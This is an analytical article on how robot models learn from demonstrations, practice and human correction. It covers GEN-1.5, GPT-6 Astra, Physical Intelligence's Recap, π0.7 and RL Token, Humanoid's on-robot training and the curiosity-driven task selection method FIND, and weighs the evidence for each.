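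All of these figures come from the company, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests. Skild AI announced its own in-context learner for manipulation, S1, in the same month, which makes it more plausible that the approach works but doesn't confirm GEN-1.5's numbers.

### Combined prompts and improvised tools

Operators can also put two demonstrations in the window. Given separate recordings of someone unzipping a pouch and someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence. In between, it repositioned its hands and corrected its grip with movements that neither recording contained. Generalist suggests assembling longer tasks from a small library of such recordings. The window's length limits this for now, since two 12-second demonstrations leave only six seconds for current observations.

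For some tasks, the demonstration can come from a simulator. The real robot performed these tasks with objects of different sizes in different positions, even though the pretraining data contained no simulation. A scripted program or an RL agent can therefore supply the example instead of a person, but someone still has to build the simulated task. In some cases, the robot also copied a person who had just done the task with bare hands in front of its cameras.

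The most striking examples involve tools and come from a fine-tuned model, not a prompted one. It had trained on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a banana instead of the brush, it swept with that. When it was given a dustpan, it lifted the block on the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl, a method the training examples had not shown.

Generalist checked whether the pretraining data already included this task by running a language search over its 1,891,392 scenes, and the closest matches bore little resemblance to it. The check is useful, but a language search can miss actions that a scene's description leaves out. For example, a clip described as "cleaning the kitchen" might well show someone emptying a dustpan into a bin, which is nearly the same movement. The videos show that the robot can improvise, but not how often it succeeds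 when it does.

The models can improvise in unwanted ways. Models fine-tuned to put one block in one bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour. Generalist had already acknowledged in its GEN-1 announcement that unrequested behaviour can be a problem, because a robot's actions have physical consequences.

### A new skill or a reminder?

These results could mean that GEN-1.5 learns a new skill from the demonstration, or that it already has most of the skill and the demonstration indicates which one to use. Generalist leans towards the second explanation, describing adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

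The company's main evidence is that ten gradient steps change the weights by less than 0.15%. By itself this is weak, because ten small steps can't move the weights far whatever the model learns. A small change in weights can also change behaviour a lot. If the weights change by Δθ, the model's output f changes by approximately ∇f · Δθ, which can be large when Δθ points along ∇f. The 83% success rate after only ten steps is better evidence. Ten steps could hardly teach a model to see, grasp and twist from nothing, so most of those abilities must have been there already.

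The improvisation supports the same conclusion. It gets stronger with fewer gradient steps, presumably because a lightly adapted model stays closer to its pretrained behavior.

The ten tasks can't show whether a demonstration teaches the model something new or only reminds it of its pretraining, because jars, zippers and wallets are everyday objects. Generalist says it didn't deliberately put the test tasks into the pretraining data, but recordings from homes probably contain many people opening jars. A better test would use tasks that are less and less like anything in the data. If demonstrations only serve as reminders, success should collapse once the data contains nothing relevant. It would also help to run the same tasks with an empty prompt or a demonstration of the wrong task, since a closed jar on a table already suggests what to do.

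For the ten tasks, it seems more likely that the demonstration reminded the model of skills it already had. The robot's use of the dustpan is modest evidence that the model can also combine what it knows into something it was never shown. Even so, this use was new only to the robot, since people have long used dustpans this way.

### What remains after the demonstration

Once the demonstration D leaves the window, the policy is π_θ(a | o_{t−k}, …, o_t) with the same θ as before, so the robot behaves as if it had never received the example. An operator can save the recording and insert it again next week, but the demonstration is then stored in the operator's files rather than in the model. The hundredth prompted task is also no easier to learn than the first, because the first 99 did not change θ.

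Fine-tuning does leave a lasting change, but Generalist fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for each task. Its success doesn't show that a single model could learn hundreds of tasks without forgetting the old ones.

A person also decides what the robot should learn. In the company's demonstration, an operator uses a drag-and-drop interface to place chosen recordings in the context. Since the robot's own attempts can serve as prompts, it could in principle try something, save what worked and use it as its next example. But it would need a way to choose tasks and judge its attempts, which in-context learning doesn't provide.

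### GPT-6 Astra: basic tasks without an example

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do some robot tasks without any demonstration. It is a general model, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promotes for computer use, software engineering and science. Vedder reports that Astra's pretraining data included first-person recordings of people and recordings of teleoperated robots, and thinks Astra can control robots because of this data. If Vedder is right, Astra is a second case in which demonstrations produced a broad ability.

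There is little evidence about the training data, though. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) says that Astra controls robot arms without special robot training. Both accounts could be true if Huxiu means that nobody trained Astra for those particular arms. Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) links the ability to a jump in spatial reasoning that also showed in Astra's 3D modelling. Nobody outside OpenAI can test which explanation is right by retraining Astra without the robot data.

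Astra usually controls an arm by looking at camera images and choosing where the gripper should go next. Conventional software converts that position into joint movements. One of the first evaluations came from Robocurve, which Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes as an independent tester of robots. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Robocurve found Astra better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at basic manipulation, at a cost of $0.94 per run compared with Claude's $2.12, but both models failed at fine precision. Huxiu reports a similar contrast from 20-trial tests, in which Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

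Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the largest direct comparison with specialised robot models in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They ran Astra 50 times on each of 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, with no demonstrations and no learned robot policy between the model and the arms. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 public robot policies, the best of which reached 19.34%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 managed 0.88% with the same interface. Astra had one advantage over the robot policies, because it was given a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it.

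Results varied widely between tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 4.7% for the best robot policy. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best robot policy did in 59.3% of trials. Zhang and colleagues also started tests on real robots, but stopped after Astra's unsafe movements damaged hardware.

Other outside groups have reported broadly similar results. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra reliably picked up and placed objects on real hardware without examples, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Astra scored 90% on an object-selection test with a real two-armed robot, at about $5 per attempt, while a classical control system scored 30%. In an Nvidia study reported by Radar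 Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026), an Astra-based agent outperformed the best specialised model in simulation, by 74.8% to 51.0%.

It is less clear whether Astra can learn from a demonstration as GEN-1.5 does. On five simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised Astra's success rate from 64% to 86% by supplying video frames, written steps and recorded movements from the same task in a different scene. Giving it only the first and last frames lowered the rate to 46%. But when Zhang and colleagues added one demonstration in 340 matched trials, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with text. They suggest that Astra may have copied the example's positions, which didn't fit the new layout. Their prompts already described the task, so a demonstration had less to add.

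Astra can also correct itself during an attempt. Zhang and colleagues reversed the robot's coordinate axes without explaining the change, and Astra still picked up the object in four of eight trials. In one of them, it noted that it had confused forward and backward. This is learning from the consequences of actions, as Sutton asks for, but the setup saved no memory or weight changes for the next attempt.

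Speed is a more immediate obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each. The simulator had to pause for nearly three hours in total during these calls, but a real robot can't pause halfway through a step.

Despite these limits, OpenAI has disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to its general-model and product groups. A spokesperson said the company did so after finding that models such as Astra could control robots directly (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

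A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a November test by Artificial Analysis that used a simulated robot. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 new attempts, with perfect results on a toy piano and an abacus. In the dishwasher task, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

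## Practice on real robots with human correction: Recap and π0.7

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has its robots repeat a task hundreds of times and then retrains the model on data from those attempts. Unlike prompting GEN-1.5, this changes the model's weights. The company calls the method Recap, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", and the resulting models π∗0.6.

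Recap begins with imitation, which fits Patel's view that RL needs a starting skill. The company pretrains a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, before the robot starts to practise.

### From attempts to labels

In some practice episodes the robot works alone, and in others an expert can take over by remote control, as in human-gated DAgger. People decide whether each episode succeeded. In the evaluations reported in Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), human raters judged each episode on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined these judgments into a single verdict of success or failure. The system only works out which moments of the episode helped, and this is what *π∗0.6* refers to when it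 says that in RL "the robot judges for itself which of its behaviors were better or worse".

It is still hard to work out which action caused a failure. If the robot grasps an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, it may not fail until it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. Labeling the whole episode a failure doesn't show that the grasp was the mistake.

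Recap deals with this by training a *value function*, a second, smaller model that uses the camera images and the instruction to predict the total reward over the rest of the attempt. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. If success is certain, the value V(o) is minus the number of steps left, and a risk of failure lowers it further.

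The *advantage* of a stretch of N steps compares what happened with what the value function had predicted:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 40 to 30 while the robot takes 5 steps. The value rises from −40 to −30, and the five steps subtract 5, so the advantage is −5 + (−30) − (−40) = +5, meaning the robot is five steps ahead of the prediction. If the estimate had fallen only to 35, the advantage would be 0. If the robot had fumbled the portafilter and the estimate had risen to 45, it would be −10. During the practice stage of training, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement, and the researchers rescale the values so that long and short tasks are comparable.

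Recap then gives each action the text label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but worked slowly, they lowered this share to about 10%. A positive label therefore means that an action was better than most others in the data, but the action may still not be very good.

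Finally, the policy trains on all the data by behaviour cloning, with the label I as an extra input. Leaving out some technical terms, it maximises the sum of log π(a | o, I). Failed attempts stay in the training data, and their bad moments serve as examples of the "negative" label, a signal that plain cloning lacks. During deployment, the label is always set to "positive".

Bayes' rule shows why this can produce a policy that is better than its data:

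π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) · P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o)

Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter well 30% of the time, and that 80% of the good grasps but only 20% of the bad ones are labeled positive. Then 38% of all grasps are labeled positive (24% good and 14% bad), and about 63% of those are good (24/38). A policy that had learned these proportions exactly would more than double its rate of good grasps.

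The formula also implies that no label can raise the probability of an action the policy never tries, because π(a | o) is zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that exploration in Recap is "largely greedy" and depends on random variation in the policy and on human corrections. Corrections can introduce actions that the robot would not have found on its own. Recap labels every corrected action positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that the expert's corrections are good.

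After each round of practice, the researchers train again from the original pretrained model, not the previous round's weights, using all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds.

### What the practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on tasks involving espresso, cardboard boxes and laundry. The baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before any practice.

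| Task and time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 episodes alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly, 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled after the second round |
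| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, all alone | Throughput up 50% |

Throughput, the number of successes per hour, rises if the robot fails less or works faster. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest of 11 kinds of item. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

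A few hundred attempts is not much practice for gains of this size. But about half of the espresso episodes included corrections, so it's impossible to tell how much of the espresso improvement came from the robot's own experience. The T-shirt result is better evidence for practice, because people labelled the outcomes but gave no corrections. The policy was already nearly as fast as the person collecting the data, so useful corrections were hard to give.

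In a second test, the researchers laid an orange T-shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. The main text attributes this entirely to RL, without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about the boxes, where the appendix describes the 600 episodes per round as demonstrations.

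The choice of method also mattered. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers gave the same data to two established RL methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, and neither improved much on the starting policy. Recap didn't help in every round either, as box throughput fell after the first round before it doubled after the second.

All of these improvements were on tasks that people had already chosen and demonstrated. Recap also trained a separate model for each task, so practice at making espresso did not help a robot with laundry.

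### One model from several specialists

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, puts the specialists' experience into a single model. Its training data include demonstrations, videos of people, and many attempts by earlier models, among them the episodes that π∗0.6 produced during its RL training. If a model simply learned from all of these together, it would mix fast and slow, careful and clumsy ways of doing the same thing.

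*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a solution similar to Recap's label. Each episode is labeled with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5. Another label marks segments in which the robot made a mistake. The length is measured automatically, but people assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of episodes for that task reached.

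The single model matched the success rates of the π∗0.6 specialists on all four tasks and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. To find out why, Ai and colleagues trained one version without any of the robots' autonomous attempts and another without the labels. Both did worse on every task, especially in throughput. In a separate test on T-shirts and shorts, as they gradually added lower-quality demonstrations, the model with labels kept improving, while the model without labels sometimes got worse.

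This is good evidence that a new model can benefit from an earlier model's practice, though engineers had to add the recordings of that practice to a new training run. Training on old and new tasks together also reduces the risk that the model forgets old skills, but it requires keeping the whole data set. The tests don't show whether practice at making espresso made the model better at laundry, because the researchers removed the autonomous attempts for all tasks at once.

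### Shirts on an unfamiliar robot

The training data for π0.7 contained plenty of laundry folding, but none by a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms used for most of the folding data. π0.7 still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of trials. Ten operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

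In the recordings, operators of the smaller arms often approached the cloth at an angle and pressed it against the table. π0.7 instead used a vertical grasp, which suited the larger arms better. A second model generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and these improved π0.7's folding considerably.

This is a clear case of transfer between robot bodies, and stronger evidence than GEN-1.5's ten everyday tasks because it is easier to define what was missing from the training data. But the comparison with people covers only first attempts. The operators would presumably have improved after a day with the new arms, but π0.7 would have stayed the same until someone retrained it.

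### Learning to use an air fryer

Physical Intelligence's best-known example of a new task is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. In the model's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot first received only the overall instruction, made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

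After several coached attempts, the researchers used the spoken instructions to train a high-level policy that produces the next instruction based on the scene. The robot could then do the task without a coach. Ai and colleagues repeated this with four other tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, and the robot did about as well on its own as with a coach.

Nobody had to steer the robot's arms to teach it these tasks, so coaching takes much less work than teleoperation. But the coach mainly taught the robot the order of the steps. The robot could already carry out many of them when told to, and the coaching data contained no new arm movements for it to copy.

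Even the combination may not have been very new. The company searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with recordings of a Franka robot arm from the public DROID data set. It considers them quite different from the sweet potato task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be certain which tasks are new to the model. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is new.

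I think they are right about the practical benefit, but the distinction still matters for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance that resembles nothing in its data. When they removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, the model did much worse on short unfamiliar tasks than when they removed a random 20%, so its abilities depend on the breadth of the data and not just the amount. Success rates were generally 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

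### Practising one precise step

Recap retrains a model with billions of parameters, which is a slow way to fix a robot that only has trouble with the last millimetre of a task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large model frozen during practice and trains two small networks beside it. The large model's internal representation of the scene is too big for these networks to learn from quickly, so the method first trains an extra component to compress it into a short list of numbers, the RL token.

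One small network, the critic, estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success soon. The other, the actor, adjusts the movement that the large model proposes. Its training maximises

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where Q is the critic's estimate for movement a in situation x, ã is the large model's proposal, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. The actor therefore searches close to a movement that is already reasonable. When the researchers removed the penalty, performance dropped more than after any other change they tested.

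They tried the method on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. For each task, they started with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and let the robot practise for 400 to 1,000 episodes. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast as before.

The Ethernet task gives the clearest comparison with people. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the trained robot took a median of 66 time steps, about 1.3 seconds, to insert the plug. The human operators' demonstrations took 146 steps, and the original model took 228. Half of the robot's final attempts were faster than every demonstration in the data set.

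The robot also learned a way to insert the plug that was not in the demonstrations. The original model would approach the port, back away, adjust and try again. After practice, the robot usually inserted the plug in one movement, and if the plug caught on the edge, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it in. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on a mixture of demonstrations and the human corrections from practice, as in DAgger. This gave a similar success rate but a much smaller gain in speed, because the policy was still trained to copy people.

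People already know to wiggle a plug, but the robot found this small skill through its own attempts at a real socket. That makes it better evidence against the strong claim than the air fryer example, where people supplied the sequence and the training data may have supplied the movements. The skill is very narrow, though. The researchers trained new small networks for each task and did not test whether learning to insert one plug made the next one easier.

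### From bottles to cans and bags

Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, did test whether practice carries over to other objects. Its method, announced in June 2026, updates the policy's own weights while the robot practises. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes a robot that picks an item out of a cluttered container and hands it to a person. The robot practised only with water bottles, for about three days of robot time.

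The robot's success rate with bottles rose from 80% to 98%, and its throughput rose by 85%. Throughput also rose by 40% with snack cans and by 13% with small soft bags, neither of which the robot had handled during practice. The company attributes the small gain with bags partly to the robot's strong starting performance and partly to the different grasp bags need, which the robot couldn't practise on bottles.

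The robot had not practiced with the cans and bags, but the demonstrations used to train its starting policy had included them. The result therefore shows that practice with one familiar object can improve the handling of other familiar objects, especially those with a similar shape, but not that the robot would learn an unfamiliar object faster. Throughput also rises when a robot moves faster, so these two figures don't measure how much its grasping improved.

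Even so, this is transfer from real-world practice, which counts against Sutton's view that there is none. The practice also doesn't seem to have damaged the robot's other abilities. It could still pick with whichever arm the prompt specified, although it had not practised this.

To measure the gains, Humanoid also ran the frozen starting policy in about 10% of episodes during training, so that it could compare the starting and trained policies under the same conditions. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the starting policy's reward rose just as much, so something in the surroundings must have made the task easier. If Humanoid had only compared rewards before and after training, it would have attributed the whole gain to the training.

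Robots also improved at two other tasks. After about four days of practice, a robot lifting storage containers with both arms went from 122 containers an hour to 279, and its success rate rose from 77.6% to 98.9%. Another robot, moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor, went from 291 rings an hour to 412 after five days. It had practised only the picking, but it did the whole task faster.

Humanoid says it has "line of sight" to 99.9% reliability because its real robots have followed the same learning curve as simulated ones that reached 100%. This extrapolation is optimistic. To get from 98.9% to 99.9%, the container robot would have to eliminate ten of every eleven remaining failures, and it has the fewest chances to learn from the rarest ones. On the ring task, only 67% of individual grasps succeeded after training, up from 60%, though the robot could retry after a miss.

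### What people still have to do

People chose the task in all of these projects. They had a robot practise inserting an Ethernet plug, for example, and in the RL Token experiments an operator also decided when in each practice episode the small networks should take over from the large model. Humanoid's engineers had their robot practise picking up rings because that was the hard part and they could score it automatically. None of these systems looked for its own weaknesses and chose what to practise. A method called FIND tries to do this.

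Scoring is easier to automate than choosing the task, at least where a sensor can detect success. Humanoid's ring robot practised with an automatic reward, and its other rewards also consist mainly of success signals and penalties for errors that are easy to detect. Judging whether someone would accept a folded shirt is harder to automate. Recap and RL Token used people to judge success, and π0.7 adds human scores for quality.

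Corrections were also frequent, occurring in 39% of the practice episodes for varied laundry and 51% of those for espresso. An expert operator had to watch during these episodes, so the robot's practice took up a person's working time.

Someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. The Ethernet training took two hours but produced only 15 minutes of robot data, and Physical Intelligence attributes the rest of the time to resets and other overhead. Amin and colleagues say Recap is not fully autonomous because it relies on people for resets, corrections and reward labels. They suggest that a high-level policy could eventually work out how to reset the scene.

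Physical practice can damage a robot, so it also needs safeguards that simulated practice doesn't. Humanoid's robots stop when the force at the wrist becomes too high, then quickly retrace their last movements to pull the arm back. This ends the episode, so the policy gradually learns to avoid such collisions. Engineers had to set the force limit in advance, since a robot can't safely discover by trial and error how much force will break its arm.

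People also decide when experience should change the model. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload their own data and start the fine-tuning themselves (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*). The company Humanoid wants its robots to keep learning after delivery, treating each intervention by a supervisor as a failure to avoid. People might then not have to start each round of training, but a supervisor would still have to notice when a robot had gone wrong.

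## Choosing what to practise next: FIND

A robot that gathered skills on its own would have to choose what to practise, and outside simulation a bad choice wastes valuable time. The robot would learn almost nothing from an hour spent on a task it has already mastered or on one far beyond its abilities.

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot sat in front of two joysticks. One joystick moved a toy crane, which could push a ball that the robot couldn't reach. If an engineer had rewarded the robot only for moving the ball, it would almost never have received a reward, because most random arm movements miss the joystick. Instead, the robot set itself many goals, such as moving its hand in a certain direction, and spent most of its time on the goals where it was improving fastest. It learned to control its hand, knocked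 the joystick by accident and found that the crane moved. Within a few hours it could move the ball, although nobody had told it to.

### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Such a robot needs an *intrinsic reward* to compare possible activities. It computes this reward from its own experience instead of from success at a task someone set. A *novelty* reward is higher for states the robot has rarely visited, and could be, for example, 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s.

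*Prediction error* requires a *world model*, which predicts what the robot will observe after an action. If f is the world model, s_t the current state and a_t the action, the reward is

e_t = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖

The robot therefore seeks out actions whose results the model gets wrong. *Learning progress* is the amount by which this error falls once the model has trained on the new observation:

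e_t (before training) − e_t (after training)

The difference matters when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a screen shows random static, with each pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best prediction for a pixel is 0.5, and the error is always 0.5, however long the robot watches. Suppose the robot's error in predicting how a drawer moves starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05 with practice. A robot that seeks prediction error will end up in front of the screen and stay there. A robot that seeks learning progress gains nothing more from the pixel once its prediction settles at 0.5, but gains a total of 0.35 from the drawer before moving on.

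Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the learner an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some learners eventually reached the goal consistently. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewarding novelty has a similar weakness, because every frame of static is a new image. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time.

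Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because a single observation gives only a rough idea of how much the model has improved. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the model trains, and subtract that from the current error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate the error before the last update. Both methods did better than common alternatives, but only in software. *Curiosity-Critic* was tested in a small grid world, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* on images of digits, a virtual maze and Atari games.

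### Curiosity on physical robots

Real objects can distract a curious robot nearly as much as static. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm holding a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but their movements are so hard to predict that the robot might play with them forever. The paper proposes training five world models and rewarding the robot for actions whose results the models predict differently. On static, all five eventually predict the same average, so the reward disappears. A real arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects 67% of the time, compared with 17% for an arm moving at random.

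A robot can touch objects without learning anything useful. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared exploration driven by curiosity alone with a method that also used 50 images, chosen by people, to direct a real arm towards a particular desk drawer. With the images, the arm interacted with the drawer about ten times as often and was later better at closing it. Curiosity alone gave the robot no reason to prefer the drawer to anything else it couldn't yet predict.

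Work on prediction error continues, but much of it takes place in simulation. In *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026), simulated arms that sought both novel images and prediction errors trained a vision model whose error was 14.5% lower than with arms that sought novel images alone. The arms that sought both used prediction error relative to its expected level, which worked better than the raw error. The experiment tested how well the model reconstructed images, not whether the arms had learned to do anything.

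Learning progress has been used for longer on physical robots. In the Playground Experiment, which Oudeyer also describes, a four-legged robot lay on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and hit, next to a second robot that imitated its sounds. The first robot chose actions whose results it was getting better at predicting, and went from random movements to trying its actions one at a time. Its programmers had supplied the basic movements, such as turning the head and rocking a leg, so it learned what these did rather than how to make them.

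### How FIND picks a task

FIND, a method from September 2026, chooses what to practise by how often the robot has recently failed, which is a simpler signal than learning progress. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on a real robot arm with a library of eight tabletop tasks in four reversible pairs. The robot could put a cube in a bowl or take it out, stack two cubes or unstack them, open or close a drawer, and hang a mug on a mug tree or take it down.

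Before each attempt, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, uses an image of the table to identify the possible tasks. If the mug is already on the tree, for example, the robot can take it down but not hang it up. The system picks one of the possible tasks at random, favouring those with low recent success, and the robot attempts it. The vision-language model then compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded. This judgement is used as the training reward and to update the task's success rate.

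Each task starts with the objects wherever the last one left them, so nobody has to put them back. This is called *reset-free* practice. Fang and colleagues argue that restoring an arbitrary scene can be harder than the task itself, so a robot that could always restore the scene would already have many of the skills it was meant to learn.

If p̂ᵢ is the share of successes in the last 20 attempts at task i, the task's weight is

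wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − p̂ᵢ)

and its probability of being next is wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights of all tasks that are currently possible. The small constant ε keeps mastered tasks in the rotation, so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at them. With three tasks, the rule works out as follows:

| Recent success rate | Weight | Probability if all three are possible | Probability if the hardest is impossible in this scene |
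|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 60% | 0% |

This rule would waste a lot of time on a task that looks possible but isn't. Suppose the library also included lifting a glued-down cube. Its success rate would stay at 0 and its weight at 1, so it would take up 40% of attempts alongside the three tasks in the table. If the robot's success rate on each of those three rose to 0.9, the cube's share would rise to 77%. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failure alone doesn't reveal whether a task is impossible or merely hard.

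Choosing tasks by learning progress would avoid this. The system could score each task by its success rate over the last ten attempts minus its rate over the ten before. The glued cube would score 0 − 0 = 0, a mastered task would score about 0, and a task that had gone from 0.3 to 0.5 would score 0.2. *CURIOUS* (2018) used this kind of rule to train a simulated arm, which learned to control its gripper, then to push objects, and later to place and stack them.

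But learning progress also has drawbacks on a real robot. With ten attempts in each half, chance often produces a difference of 0.2, so the system would need more attempts to tell real progress from luck. A hard task that the robot hasn't begun to learn also shows no progress, which is why CURIOUS picks some tasks at random. Its simulated arm made little progress at stacking for about the first 35,000 episodes, which would take FIND's robot 19 days of continuous practice. FIND's robot starts with much more skill, so its developers can use the simpler rule as long as they leave out impossible tasks.

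### What the robot learns from each attempt

FIND leaves the large robot model π0.5 frozen, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the eight tasks, and trains a small network to correct its movements. The combined movement is

a = clip(a_VLA + αΔa)

where a_VLA is the large model's proposed movement, Δa is the correction, α limits the size of the correction, and clip keeps the result within the permitted range. As in Physical Intelligence's RL Token method, a critic rates the movements. The robot uses the corrected movement only if the critic rates it sufficiently higher than the original. Otherwise it does what the large model proposed.

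FIND uses one correction network for all eight tasks and gives it the instruction as an input, whereas RL Token needed new small networks for each task. What FIND's network learns about gripping a cube in the bowl task could, in principle, help with stacking. Fang and colleagues did not test this, for example by measuring whether practice on seven tasks made the eighth easier to learn.

Over five runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, cutting the failure rate by more than a third. People judged these results in separate tests, with 20 attempts per task in each run. The robot still failed more than one in four attempts at short tabletop tasks, so it was far less reliable than Recap's specialists were on most of their tasks.

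The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the rule that favours weak tasks, the robot improved markedly more slowly. It also improved less when it always applied the correction, whether or not the critic expected a benefit. The researchers report these comparisons as curves. They did not compare the rule with one based on learning progress, so weighting the tasks clearly helped, but failure rate may not be the best weight.

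### Can a model judge success?

Automatic judging saves the most human labour in FIND, since people had to label the outcomes in Recap. Fang and colleagues tested five vision-language models on 100 pairs of images taken before and after an attempt. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the human labels on all 100 pairs, and the other four agreed on 95 to 98. Even with a perfect score on 100 pairs, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. During practice, the model's labels gave a final success rate of 70.4%, close to the 71.9% people measured in separate tests.

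Terra was slightly worse at judging which tasks were possible, with 96 correct answers out of 100. If the model wrongly considers a task possible, the robot fails at it, and the failure can make the system more likely to choose it again.

Two photographs make it easy to judge whether a robot has put a cube in a bowl, but partial progress is much harder to judge, as Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reward Models*. They trained a vision-language model to rate how far along a task was on an 11-step scale from 0 to 1. Its ratings were exactly right 14% of the time and within 0.2 of the correct answer 51% of the time. Random guessing would come within 0.2 about 40% of the time if all 11 levels were equally common. The test was somewhat unfair, because the "correct" answers were based on how much of the recording had elapsed, and a robot can spend half a recording making no progress.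 Using even these rough ratings to weight the training data improved results on all four real tasks tested.

FIND's judge also can't detect how the robot achieved a result. If the robot dropped the mug, picked it up and then hung it on the tree, the two images might look the same as they would after a careful attempt. This hardly matters with cubes, but a robot loading a dishwasher could get full marks even if it left a hairline crack in a plate.

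### How autonomous the practice was

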